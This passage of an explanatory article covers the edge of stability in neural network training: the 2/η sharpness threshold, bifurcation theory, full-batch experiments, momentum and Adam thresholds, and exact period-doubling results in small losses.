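# The edge of stability in neural network training as an instability threshold

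## Gradient descent, curvature and the threshold 2/η

The edge of stability is a regime of neural network training in which the largest curvature of the loss surface hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, while the weights oscillate and the loss keeps falling on average. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named the regime in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) after finding it in many kinds of network. The value 2/η is the curvature above which gradient descent diverges on a simple bowl-shaped loss. In dynamical systems theory, this kind of loss of stability is a bifurcation.

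### The update rule

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. Write w for the list of all of them. The loss L(w) is a single number that measures how badly the network with weights w fits the training examples, and training means looking for weights at which the loss is low. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, again and again:

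wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

The learning rate η, or step size, is the factor that multiplies the gradient. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient on the whole training set at every step, so its updates are deterministic. In practice, people training networks almost always estimate the gradient from small random samples of the data, called minibatches. The full-batch method is still the conceptual basis of minibatch methods, and most of the exact theory concerns it.

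The update turns one point into another. A rule applied repeatedly in this way is an iterated map, and the sequence of points it produces is an orbit. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) treats training as such an orbit. In the full-batch case, the starting weights and the learning rate determine the entire orbit.

### Curvature and sharpness

For a small displacement d from the current weights, the loss is approximately

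L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and along each one the quadratic part of the loss surface is a parabola whose curvature is the corresponding eigenvalue. A large positive eigenvalue means a narrow valley with steep walls, an eigenvalue near zero means an almost flat direction, and a negative eigenvalue means a direction in which the surface bends downwards.

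The sharpness, λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the full training loss. Researchers also use the word for other quantities, often in arguments about how well a network generalizes. Cohen and colleagues, who use the definition above, do not claim that this quantity is connected to generalization.

### Where 2/η comes from

Take a loss with one weight x and constant curvature λ > 0, so that L(x) = ½λ(x − x*)², with its minimum at x*. The gradient is λ(x − x*). Substituting it into the update rule gives

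xₜ₊₁ − x* = (1 − ηλ)(xₜ − x*)

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is between 0 and 1, this factor is positive and less than one, and x approaches the minimum from one side. If ηλ = 1, x reaches the minimum in a single step. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than one in size, so x crosses the minimum at every step and gets closer each time. At ηλ = 2 the factor is −1, and x alternates forever between two points equidistant from the minimum. Above 2 the error still alternates in sign but grows without limit. Since ηλ > 2 is the same as λ > 2/η, the stability threshold for λ is 2/η.

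With more than one weight, the same calculation holds separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian if the loss is exactly quadratic. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two weights and curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the threshold 2/η is about 22.2, above both curvatures. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 in the steep direction and 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 in the shallow one, so gradient descent converges in both. At η = 0.11 the threshold drops to about 18.2, between the two curvatures. The shallow factor improves slightly to 0.89, but the steep factor becomes −1.2. After twenty steps the error has shrunk to about a tenth of its starting size in the shallow direction and grown to about 38 times its starting size in the steep one.

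The instability may not show in the loss at first. Suppose that at η = 0.11 the weights start at distance 1 from the minimum in the shallow direction and only 0.01 in the steep one. The loss falls from 0.501 to about 0.087 by the tenth step, because the steep direction initially contributes so little to it. But the oscillation in the steep direction keeps growing, and by the eighteenth step the loss has passed 0.7.

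A network's loss is not quadratic, so the calculation describes only a local approximation. Where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, gradient descent would diverge on the quadratic approximation around that point. How gradient descent behaves on the true loss depends on the higher derivatives that the approximation leaves out.

### The descent lemma

Optimization theory reaches the same threshold by another route, which does not need a quadratic loss. In words, the descent lemma guarantees that a gradient step lowers the loss if the curvature along the step is less than 2/η. In symbols, let w⁺ = w − η∇L(w) be the next point, and suppose that no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds K anywhere on the straight line from w to w⁺. Then

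L(w⁺) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − ηK/2) ‖∇L(w)‖²

The first part of the subtracted term, η‖∇L(w)‖², is the decrease that the slope alone predicts. The correction, ½η²K‖∇L(w)‖², is the most that upward curvature can reduce this decrease. The bracket is positive exactly when η < 2/K, and the guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/K. This leads to a long-standing rule that the learning rate should be no higher than 2/λ and ideally 1/λ. Many convergence proofs for gradient descent also assume a curvature bound of this kind, called L-smoothness.

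The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary for the loss to fall. In the two-weight example at η = 0.11, the curvature in the steep direction violates the condition from the start, but the loss still falls for ten steps because the gradient at first points mostly along the shallow direction.

A stable minimum also does not guarantee that the loss falls at every step. Hofmann works this out for the loss ¼(x² − 1)², which has minima at x = 1 and x = −1, each with curvature 2. Both are stable for every η below 1, but the loss is guaranteed to fall at every step, from every starting point that leads to one of them, only for η up to 2(√2 − 1), about 0.83. At η = 0.9, a step from x = 1.27 goes to about x = 0.57 and raises the loss from 0.094 to 0.114, although the orbit eventually converges. The curvature of this loss is 3x² − 1, which is 2 at the minimum but about 3.8 at x = 1.27, well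 above the threshold 2/η of about 2.2. Stability limits the curvature only at the minimum, so it does not provide the bound along the whole step that the lemma needs.

### Fixed points, multipliers and bifurcations

A fixed point of a map f is a point x* where f(x*) = x*. For gradient descent, these are the points where the gradient is zero, which include all the minima. The multiplier of a fixed point is the factor by which one step scales a small deviation from it. With one weight, it is the derivative of the map, 1 − ηL″(x*). With many weights, the derivative is the Jacobian matrix I − ηH, which has one multiplier, 1 − ηλᵢ, for each eigenvalue λᵢ of the Hessian H. The fixed point attracts nearby orbits if every multiplier has absolute value below one, and repels some of them if any multiplier has absolute value above one.

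A period-two orbit is a pair of points between which the map alternates, so that f(x₁) = x₂ and f(x₂) = x₁. Each point is a fixed point of the map applied twice, so with one weight the orbit's multiplier is the product of the derivatives at the two points. The orbit can therefore be stable even if the curvature at one point is above 2/η, as long as the lower curvature at the other keeps the product between −1 and 1.

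On a quadratic loss, gradient descent has period-two orbits only when ηλ = 2 exactly. Above that value, the oscillation grows without settling into such an orbit. Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, attribute this to the quadratic's third and fourth derivatives both being zero. On other losses, gradient descent can oscillate stably past the threshold, and the loss's higher derivatives determine whether it does (the supercritical case) or not (the subcritical case).

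A bifurcation is a qualitative change in the orbits of a system as a parameter varies, such as a stable fixed point losing its stability or a new periodic orbit appearing. In the textbook setting, the parameter is controlled from outside the system, and for gradient descent the natural choice is η. However, the multiplier 1 − ηλ depends only on the product of the learning rate η and the curvature λ, so it also moves towards −1 when λ rises at fixed η, as happens when a network trains at a constant learning rate. The curvature then depends on the changing weights and is not an outside parameter, which is one reason for caution in applying the textbook theory.

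### Flip and Hopf

A fixed point loses stability when a multiplier crosses out of the unit circle, the complex numbers of size one. In a flip, or period-doubling, bifurcation, a real multiplier passes through −1. Small deviations then change sign at every step as they grow, and a period-two orbit appears near the threshold. In a Hopf bifurcation, called a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation for maps, a pair of complex multipliers leaves the circle together, and small deviations spiral outwards. The sway of a badly loaded trailer behind a car is a Hopf-type instability.

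Under plain gradient descent, a minimum cannot lose stability through a Hopf bifurcation, which requires non-real multipliers. The multipliers of gradient descent are the eigenvalues of I − ηH. The Hessian H of a smooth loss is symmetric because the order of partial derivatives does not matter, so I − ηH is symmetric too, and a real symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. (If Hv = μv for some nonzero, possibly complex vector v, then v̄ᵀHv = μv̄ᵀv. The left side equals its own complex conjugate, and v̄ᵀv is a positive real number, so μ is real.) Real multipliers can cross the unit circle only at +1 or −1. A multiplier equals +1 when the curvature in its direction is zero, whatever the learning rate. As η or the curvature λ grows, the multiplier 1 − ηλ decreases and crosses the circle at −1. Mulayoff and Stich (2026) identify this crossing as a flip bifurcation in *On the Stability of Nonlinear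 Dynamics in GD and SGD*.

Symmetry rules out instability by rotation only at a fixed point. The Jacobian of a period-two orbit is a product of two symmetric matrices, which need not be symmetric and can have complex eigenvalues, so an existing oscillation might in principle lose stability by rotation.

The result also requires a single loss. When two networks train against each other, each on its own loss, the combined Jacobian is generally not symmetric, and *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) notes that complex eigenvalues are common. In the simplest case, one player adjusts x to lower the product xy while the other adjusts y to raise it. The update takes (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), and its multipliers, 1 ± iη, lie outside the unit circle for every positive η.

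Momentum is a milder exception. It adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, which doubles the number of multipliers and lets some of them be complex. *Accelerated Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* (2023) attributes the spiralling of such methods near a critical point to these complex multipliers. In Polyak's standard version, the two multipliers for each curvature have product β, so complex ones have size √β, which is less than one, and cannot cause instability. Stability on a quadratic ends when a real multiplier reaches −1, at the higher curvature (2 + 2β)/η that Cohen and colleagues derive.

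### Why finite steps matter

If the learning rate shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows in proportion, gradient descent approaches a continuous motion called gradient flow:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares it to a heavily damped marble that slides down the loss surface without inertia. Along this motion the chain rule gives

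dL/dt = ∇L(w)·dw/dt = −‖∇L(w)‖²

Along gradient flow, the loss strictly decreases wherever the gradient is nonzero. To leave a point and return to it, a path would need the loss to rise back to its earlier value, so gradient flow has no periodic orbits, whatever the loss function or its curvature.

Gradient descent is Euler's method for this equation. It follows the current slope for a time η, then recomputes the slope. On the one-weight quadratic, gradient flow multiplies the error by e^(−ηλ) over a time η, while gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, the first two terms of the power series for e^(−ηλ). The first two rows below show the shallow and steep directions of the two-weight example at η = 0.09, and the last shows the steep direction at η = 0.11.

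| ηλ | Factor per step, gradient descent | Factor over the same time, gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.914 |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.165 |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | 0.111 |

Gradient descent and gradient flow agree closely when ηλ is small. As ηλ grows, the flow only converges faster, while gradient descent overshoots the minimum, and past ηλ = 2 each overshoot is larger than the last. The instability therefore comes from taking finite steps, not from the loss surface alone. Numerical analysts see the same effect in stiff equations, where they treat it as an error to remove with a smaller step or a better scheme. In training, large-step gradient descent is the intended algorithm, and smaller steps make training slower.

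Two questions follow. The first is whether the evidence from real networks, whose losses are not quadratic and whose curvature changes as they learn, shows that bifurcation theory applies to their training. The second is how different this optimizer instability is from the sudden changes that researchers sometimes see in a trained model's behavior.

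## Full-batch experiments on sharpness and learning rate

Before 2021, several groups came close to determining experimentally whether the threshold 2/η governs the training of real networks.

### Earlier observations

Cohen and colleagues trace this history. In 2018, Xing and colleagues noticed that full-batch gradient descent lowers the loss unevenly and bounces between the walls of a valley in the loss surface. That year, Wu and colleagues measured the sharpness at the solutions that full-batch runs reached. Stability requires only that the sharpness be below 2/η, but they found values close to 2/η, which measurements at the end of a run could not explain. In 2020, Kopitkov and Indelman saw the largest eigenvalue of a closely related matrix rise and level off at 2/η under a squared-error loss.

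In 2019, Jastrzębski and colleagues tracked the sharpness during training, but with minibatches. It rose early on and peaked at a lower level with larger learning rates and smaller minibatches. When they removed the part of each update along the sharpest direction, the sharpness rose further than usual, which suggests that movement in that direction limits it. In 2020, they conjectured that training raises the sharpness for as long as the optimizer is stable. Their stability criterion reduces to 2/η when the minibatch is the whole training set, so the conjecture amounts to a prediction of the edge of stability. They ran no full-batch experiments, so they did not observe it.

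### The tanh network

In their main experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network has two hidden layers of 200 units, the smooth activation function tanh and about 657,000 weights. They used two losses in separate runs. The mean squared error compares the network's ten outputs with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

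A Hessian for 657,000 weights has more than 400 billion entries, so researchers estimate its largest eigenvalue without writing out the matrix. The usual method, which *Taming Curvature* (2026) reviews, is power iteration. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian, which turns the vector towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. Each multiplication takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient.

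Cohen and colleagues first trained the network with a learning rate of 2/600, which puts the threshold at 600. Under the squared-error loss, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of training, a tendency they named progressive sharpening. The sharpness was still below 600 when the network reached 99% training accuracy.

They then raised the learning rate to 0.01, which lowers the threshold to 200, and the sharpness reached that value partway through training. They recorded the top eigenvector of the Hessian at that point and tracked the position of the weights along it. The position swung back and forth with growing amplitude, much as it would on a quadratic. For roughly 215 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably, and the loss kept falling, but then it spiked. It later resumed its fall, with frequent small increases, whereas on a quadratic the run would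 have diverged.

Across a range of learning rates, the loss fell at every step until the sharpness crossed 2/η. After that, the loss fell unevenly while the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η. The sharpness exceeded this threshold by a tiny amount under squared-error loss and by somewhat more under cross-entropy.

Cohen and colleagues also plotted the sharpness against time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by η. The curves for different learning rates then lay on top of one another until each reached its own threshold. All the runs were following a single path, the one that gradient flow takes, and left it at different points. This gives a simple rule for which learning rates lead to instability. Let λ₀ be the sharpness at initialization and λmax the highest sharpness along the gradient flow path:

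- If η is below 2/λmax, gradient descent follows the path to the end and never becomes unstable.
- If η is between 2/λmax and 2/λ₀, gradient descent follows the path until the sharpness reaches 2/η, and soon afterwards departs from it.

The rule holds for many but not all of the networks tested. A small Transformer (the architecture behind language models) and a deep linear network reached the threshold without first following the gradient flow path.

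### Changing the learning rate and the loss

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the learning rate causes the sharpness to plateau at 2/η or whether it would have stopped rising there anyway. They trained the tanh network at η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300. The same happened with a convolutional network and with both losses. Because nothing else about the run changed, this is the study's strongest evidence that the learning rate sets the level of the plateau.

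In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues replaced the loss at a chosen step with its quadratic approximation around the current weights, continued gradient descent on that, and compared the result with training on the true loss. With the squared-error loss and η = 2/200, the two loss curves nearly coincided after switches at steps 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, before the network reached the edge of stability. After switches at steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000, the run on the approximation quickly diverged, while the run on the true loss kept making progress. The second derivatives therefore predict where the instability starts, but the higher-order terms must contain it, and theorists have since proposed several mechanisms for how they do so.

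The instability also involves more than one direction. Cohen and colleagues tracked the Hessian's six largest eigenvalues, and each rose and then levelled off. Under the squared-error loss, all six settled just above 2/η, while under cross-entropy some of the smaller ones settled below it.

These results are evidence against the old rule that the learning rate should be about 1/λ. Cohen and colleagues tested the rule by resetting the learning rate to 1/λ at every step. A fixed learning rate of 1/λ₀ trained the network faster, even though training became unstable and the loss often rose. The adaptive rule was slower because progressive sharpening kept reducing its learning rate.

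### Standard image classifiers

Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiment on eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with several activation functions, and on a Transformer trained on text. In each case the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. They then trained three standard image classifiers on the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images. VGG and ResNet are families of convolutional networks, and batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training.

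To see how far the sharpness would rise without instability, Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow numerically. For the VGG with batch normalization, the sharpness rose from 6.38 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout training, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009. They calculated, without running it, that training at that rate would take at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, gradient descent trained the same network in 329 steps, about a fiftieth as many.

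Running gradient flow to the end on the other two networks would have taken too much computation, because high curvature requires the numerical method to take tiny steps. The table therefore compares the steps needed to reach the accuracy at which those runs stopped.

| Network | Initial sharpness | Highest sharpness observed under gradient flow | Training accuracy reached | Steps at a stable rate (calculated) | Steps at a large rate (run) |
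|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalization | 6.38 | 2,227.6 | 99% | at least 16,622 | 329 (η = 0.16) |
| VGG without batch normalization | 0.64 | 2,461.8 | 37.1% | at least 9,876 | 355 (η = 0.16) |
| ResNet with batch normalization | 1.07 | 760.6 | 43.2% | at least 26,923 | 99 (η = 2.0) |

For these networks, training reaches the edge of stability at any learning rate a practitioner would consider. The sharpness values are approximate because Cohen and colleagues computed them on 5,000 of the 50,000 images.

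### Where sharpness rises little, or falls

Progressive sharpening depends on the network and the task. Cohen and colleagues varied the width of the tanh network from 32 to 1,024 units per layer, with five random initializations for each width, and found that wider networks sharpened less. This agrees with the theoretical result that the Hessian stays almost constant during training in a certain limit of infinite width. Networks with fewer layers and networks trained on fewer examples also sharpened less. Harder tasks led to more sharpening. When they fitted a small network to 20 points on a polynomial curve, the sharpness grew by a factor of 1.2 for degree three, 3.2 for degree four and 63.5 for degree five. If the sharpness barely rises, stable learning rates can be reasonable, and only a narrow range of larger ones leads to the edge of stability.

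Under cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training. With two classes, the Hessian is approximately an average over the training examples, each weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This weight is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, gradient descent can lower the loss further by scaling up the last layer, which pushes p towards 1. The weights p(1 − p) then shrink and pull the sharpness down, even though the other factor in the Hessian, which depends on how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters, continues to grow. Squared-error loss doesn't have these weights, so the sharpness doesn't drop in this way.

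There are smaller exceptions. With batch normalization and very small learning rates, the sharpness at the weights themselves sometimes levelled off below 2/η, and only the sharpness at points between successive steps reached the threshold. Some networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero, became unstable slightly before the sharpness reached 2/η. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the kinks make the quadratic approximation unreliable even over short distances. A linear network with 20 layers reached the threshold and stayed there, but its loss fell steadily apart from one brief blip, so the uneven loss usual at the edge of stability does not always appear.

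The precise results also apply only to full-batch training. With small minibatches, the sharpness stays lower and may not settle at a fixed value. Cohen and colleagues had no explanation for progressive sharpening.

### Catapults

The rule for learning rates does not cover values above 2/λ₀, for which gradient descent is unstable from the first step. Lewkowycz and colleagues studied this case in 2020. They found that gradient descent sometimes diverges, as the quadratic approximation predicts, but sometimes makes a jump, which they called a catapult, to a flatter region where the learning rate is stable, and then converges.

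A loss with two weights, ½u²v², shows how it can happen. Every point with u = 0 is a minimum, and the curvature across this valley is v², so the valley is narrow where v is large. The gradient descent updates are

u → u(1 − ηv²)  and  v → v(1 − ηu²)

With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. Suppose gradient descent starts at u = 0.1 and v = 5, where v² = 25 exceeds it. The first factor is −1.5, so u changes sign and grows. At first v hardly changes, but as u grows, the second factor shrinks v and the valley widens. The loss climbs from 0.125 to about 8.1 by the seventh step, when v² has dropped to 17.7, below the threshold. From then on u shrinks, and the weights settle at a minimum with curvature of about 12.7, flatter than the one they started near.

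In a catapult, the sharpness starts above 2/η and ends well below it, whereas at the edge of stability it rises to 2/η from below and stays near it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the two may have the same cause, and that the edge of stability might be an endless series of very small catapults. The two can also be hard to tell apart in practice. In the table, the ResNet at η = 2.0 started with a sharpness of 1.07, slightly above the threshold of 1.0.

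### Momentum

Optimizers with momentum have different stability thresholds, which makes them a useful test. If the sharpness plateau reflects the optimizer's stability, changing only the optimizer should move the plateau by a predictable amount.

Nesterov momentum, a variant that evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights, has the threshold (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)), which is lower than Polyak's (2 + 2β)/η. At the common setting β = 0.9, the thresholds are about 1.36/η for Nesterov and 3.8/η for Polyak. Cohen and colleagues trained four networks with both methods and both losses at several learning rates. In each case, the sharpness rose to the optimizer's threshold, then stayed just above it or oscillated around it, quickly in some runs and slowly in others. Momentum can raise the loss even when it is stable, so for these optimizers the sharpness is a better indicator of stability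 than the loss.

### Adam and preconditioned sharpness

Practitioners train many networks, including Transformers, with Adam, an optimizer that combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight. It keeps a running average ν of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's update by √ν, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. Weights with large recent gradients therefore take relatively smaller steps. Let P be the diagonal matrix with the entries √ν + ε. Without momentum, the update is

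w → w − ηP⁻¹∇L(w)

If P is constant, this is ordinary gradient descent in rescaled coordinates. With y = P^(1/2)w, the gradient with respect to y is P^(−1/2)∇L(w), and each update subtracts η times this gradient from y. The Hessian in the new coordinates is P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), and its largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021) used this matrix to judge the stability of Adam, but its simple model left out momentum and changes in P.

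Momentum changes the threshold from 2/η to a much higher value. Adam's version averages the gradients:

mₜ₊₁ = β₁mₜ + (1 − β₁)∇L(wₜ)

and moves the weights by −η times this average, rescaled by P⁻¹. Along a rescaled direction with curvature a, eliminating m gives a recurrence for the distance x from the minimum:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)a)xₜ − β₁xₜ₋₁

Its multipliers z solve z² − (1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)a)z + β₁ = 0. Instability begins when one of them reaches −1. Substituting z = −1 gives η(1 − β₁)a = 2 + 2β₁, so the threshold is

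a = (2 + 2β₁) / (η(1 − β₁))

At the usual setting β₁ = 0.9, the threshold is 3.8/(0.1η), or 38/η. Most of the increase over 2/η comes from the factor 1 − β₁, which scales each new gradient to a tenth of its size. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) gives the equivalent condition for momentum, λ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) < 2/η.

Because P changes at every step, Adam does not follow a fixed linear recurrence even on a quadratic loss, so an eigenvalue does not necessarily determine whether it is stable. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) first saved ν from the middle of a full-batch Adam run and trained the same network from scratch with ν fixed at that value. This "frozen Adam" should have a threshold of exactly 38/η, and the preconditioned sharpness did rise to 38/η and level off there.

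They then trained the network with ordinary full-batch Adam. The preconditioned sharpness again settled at the value in the formula, including when they varied η, β₁ and β₂ (which controls how quickly ν changes). This held even at β₂ = 0.9, where P changes quickly and the comparison with frozen Adam should be weakest. The preconditioned sharpness also settled at 38/η for three other image networks, and near the corresponding threshold for each of eight other adaptive optimizers or variants of Adam. At extremely small learning rates, however, it sometimes levelled off below the threshold.

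Under real Adam, unlike gradient descent, the ordinary sharpness continued to rise after training reached the edge of stability. Under frozen Adam it mostly stopped rising. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 steps of real Adam at the small learning rate of 0.00005 and found a cycle. The preconditioned sharpness rises past the threshold, and the weights begin to oscillate. The oscillation produces large gradients, which increase ν and therefore P. The larger P brings the preconditioned sharpness back below the threshold, the large gradients disappear, and the cycle repeats. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising throughout. At a larger learning rate, the ordinary sharpness fell along with the preconditioned sharpness, much as it does in a catapult.

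As a result, the learning rate limits curvature much less strictly under Adam. At comparable training speeds, Adam reached considerably sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum. The comparison depends on speed because momentum with a small learning rate can reach sharper solutions than Adam with a large one.

### When sharpening occurs

Most of these experiments used learning rates at which the sharpness would reach the threshold. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) covered a much wider range. Lee and Lee trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers, none of them Adam-type, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards, for 200,000 steps per run. They used minibatches of 4,096 images, so the runs were large-batch but not strictly full-batch.

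To compare optimizers, they multiplied each learning rate by the factor by which the optimizer amplifies a constant gradient. For standard momentum with β = 0.9 this factor is 10. Plotted against the resulting effective learning rate, the final sharpness followed nearly the same curve for every optimizer until the run reached the edge of stability. The curve has three parts:

- At low learning rates, the sharpness ends below its initial value, and the loss hardly falls.
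- At intermediate rates, the final sharpness increases with the learning rate and eventually exceeds its initial value, and the loss falls much faster.
- At high rates, the sharpness is inversely proportional to the learning rate, as the threshold formula predicts.

Lee and Lee conclude that progressive sharpening occurs only if the sharpness ends up above its initial value. At high learning rates, the threshold can lie below the initial sharpness, which prevents the sharpness from rising. At low rates, the sharpness decreases because 200,000 tiny steps cover only a short stretch of the gradient flow path. The sharpness curves overlap when plotted against time, and the sharpness falls before it rises, so a run at a very low learning rate can end before the rise begins. Cohen and colleagues also saw a brief initial dip, but Lee and Lee show that it can last for a whole training run.

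Polyak and Nesterov momentum with β = 0.9 amplify a constant gradient equally, and their sharpness curves were almost identical up to the edge of stability. The curves then separated because the two methods have different stability thresholds. The network and the data thus determine how sharpness approaches the threshold set by the optimizer.

### From a threshold to a bifurcation

Three of the optimizers in Lee and Lee's study pass the gradient through two momentum filters in sequence. Their multipliers can leave the unit circle at points other than −1. One of the three has complex multipliers that leave at an angle of 30 degrees, so the oscillation repeats about every twelve steps instead of every two, as it does at −1. For these optimizers too, the sharpness settled where the formula predicted. A plateau at the stability threshold is therefore not enough to identify which kind of bifurcation,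 if any, takes place there.

For plain gradient descent, the only candidate for a bifurcation at a minimum is a flip, and the alternating oscillations that Cohen and colleagues recorded after sharpness crossed 2/η are consistent with one. But the same growing alternation appears on a quadratic loss, where no stable oscillation exists past the threshold. A supercritical flip would also produce a period-two orbit whose size depends on the third and fourth derivatives of the loss. Sharpness measurements do not determine these derivatives, and a sharpness near 2/η does not show that the weights have settled into alternating between two points. The full-batch experiments establish that linear stability analysis predicts a threshold and that the sharpness of many networks rises to it and stays there, but they do not yet establish a bifurcation.

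## Exact results on period doubling in small models

For losses with one or two weights, theorists can calculate the oscillation past the threshold exactly. Gradient descent undergoes a flip bifurcation in these models, which takes one of two very different forms.

### Two losses with the same threshold

Mulayoff and Stich compare two losses with a single weight:

L₋(x) = ½x² − ¼x⁴  and  L₊(x) = ½x² + ¼x⁴

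Both have a minimum at x = 0 with curvature 1, so gradient descent becomes unstable there at η = 2. The curvature of L₋ is 1 − 3x², which decreases away from the minimum, while the curvature of L₊ is 1 + 3x², which increases.

The gradient of L₋ is x − x³, and one step takes x to (1 − η)x + ηx³. An orbit that alternates between x and −x must satisfy (1 − η)x + ηx³ = −x. Dividing by x gives ηx² = η − 2, so the two points are

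x = ±√((η − 2)/η)

Gradient descent with step size η on the loss x²/2 − x⁴/4 has an orbit that alternates between the points ±√(1 − 2/η), which exist only when η is above 2. At η = 2.1 the points are ±0.218. The derivative of one step is 1 − η + 3ηx², which equals 2η − 5 at either point. Its absolute value is below one for η between 2 and 3, so the orbit is stable in that range. At η = 2.1 the derivative is −0.8, so each step shrinks a small deviation from the orbit by a fifth.

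For L₊ the same calculation gives x = ±√((2 − η)/η), which exists only when η is below 2. The factor is again 2η − 5, which is less than −1 for η below 2, so the orbit is unstable. At η = 1.9 its points are ±0.229 and the factor is −1.2. Gradient descent converges to the minimum from any start between these points and diverges from any start outside them. As η rises to 2, the two points move toward the minimum (at η = 1.99 they are ±0.071), and the range of starting points that converge shrinks to the minimum itself.

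The table follows both losses from x = 0.05 at η = 2.1 and gives the distance from the minimum.

| Step | L₋ | L₊ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| 12 | 0.132 | 0.200 |
| 18 | 0.178 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 0.189 | about 26,600 |

The first few steps on L₋ and L₊ are similar because the quadratic part of the loss dominates near the minimum. Then the oscillation on L₋ grows more slowly and its amplitude approaches 0.218, while the oscillation on L₊ grows faster than exponentially.

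L₋ has a soft onset, or supercritical flip. Just past the threshold the oscillation is small, and it grows with the learning rate. If the learning rate then drops below 2, the weight converges to the minimum. L₊ has a hard onset, or subcritical flip. The weight has no small oscillation to settle into, and a large enough disturbance causes divergence even slightly below the threshold.

### The first Lyapunov coefficient

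For a general loss with one weight, two steps of gradient descent at the threshold determine which kind of onset occurs. Let x be the distance from the minimum and set η = 2/L″, with all derivatives evaluated at the minimum. One step is then

x → −x + bx² + cx³ + …

with b = −ηL‴/2 and c = −ηL⁗/6. Applying the step twice cancels the quadratic terms and leaves

x → x − 2(b² + c)x³ + …

If b² + c is positive, two steps bring the weight slightly closer to the minimum, and if it is negative, they take it slightly further away. This number is the first Lyapunov coefficient. Substituting η = 2/L″ gives

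b² + c = (3(L‴)² − L″L⁗) / (3(L″)²)

The denominator is positive, so the coefficient has the same sign as 3(L‴)² − L″L⁗. The flip is supercritical if the coefficient is positive and subcritical if it is negative. The coefficient is 2 for L₋ and −2 for L₊.

A negative fourth derivative makes the oscillation stable because the valley flattens away from the minimum. A nonzero third derivative, which makes the valley lopsided, also favors stability, whichever side is steeper. Just past the threshold, the growth from the linear term balances the pull of the cubic term when the squared amplitude is proportional to the distance past the threshold, so the amplitude grows as the square root of that distance. On L₋ the amplitude is 0.071 at η = 2.01 and 0.218 at η = 2.1, about three times as large at ten times the distance.

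The third derivative must be squared in the expression 3(L‴)² − L″L⁗, whose sign determines whether a flip is supercritical or subcritical. The preprint *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) omits the square in two places, writing 3L‴/L″ − L⁗, but includes it in a definition elsewhere. Hofmann's double well, ¼(x² − 1)², shows that the square is needed. Its minima at 1 and −1 are mirror images, so their flips must be of the same kind. Both have L″ = 2 and L⁗ = 6, while L‴ is 6 at the first and −6 at the second. The squared expression is 96 at both minima. Gan's version without the square is 3 at the first and −15 at the second, which would make one flip supercritical and the other subcritical.

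Chen and Bruna's *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* derives the one-weight condition and applies it to the squared error (g(x) − y)², where g is a one-parameter model and y is the target. If g has a nonzero slope where it fits the target, stable oscillation requires g′g‴ < 6(g″)² there. The paper's list of suitable functions includes sine, tanh, the sigmoid and powers above the first. A linear g fails the condition because both sides are zero, and its loss is exactly quadratic.

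### More than one weight

With several weights, gradient descent first becomes unstable along the sharpest direction, the top eigenvector v of the Hessian. Chen and Bruna guessed that the one-weight condition, with all derivatives taken along v, would be necessary for stable oscillation. Mulayoff and Stich proved that it is sufficient but not necessary. Their exact criterion includes every eigenvector vᵢ of the Hessian, with its curvature λᵢ:

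3 Σᵢ (D³L[v, v, vᵢ])² / λᵢ > D⁴L[v, v, v, v]

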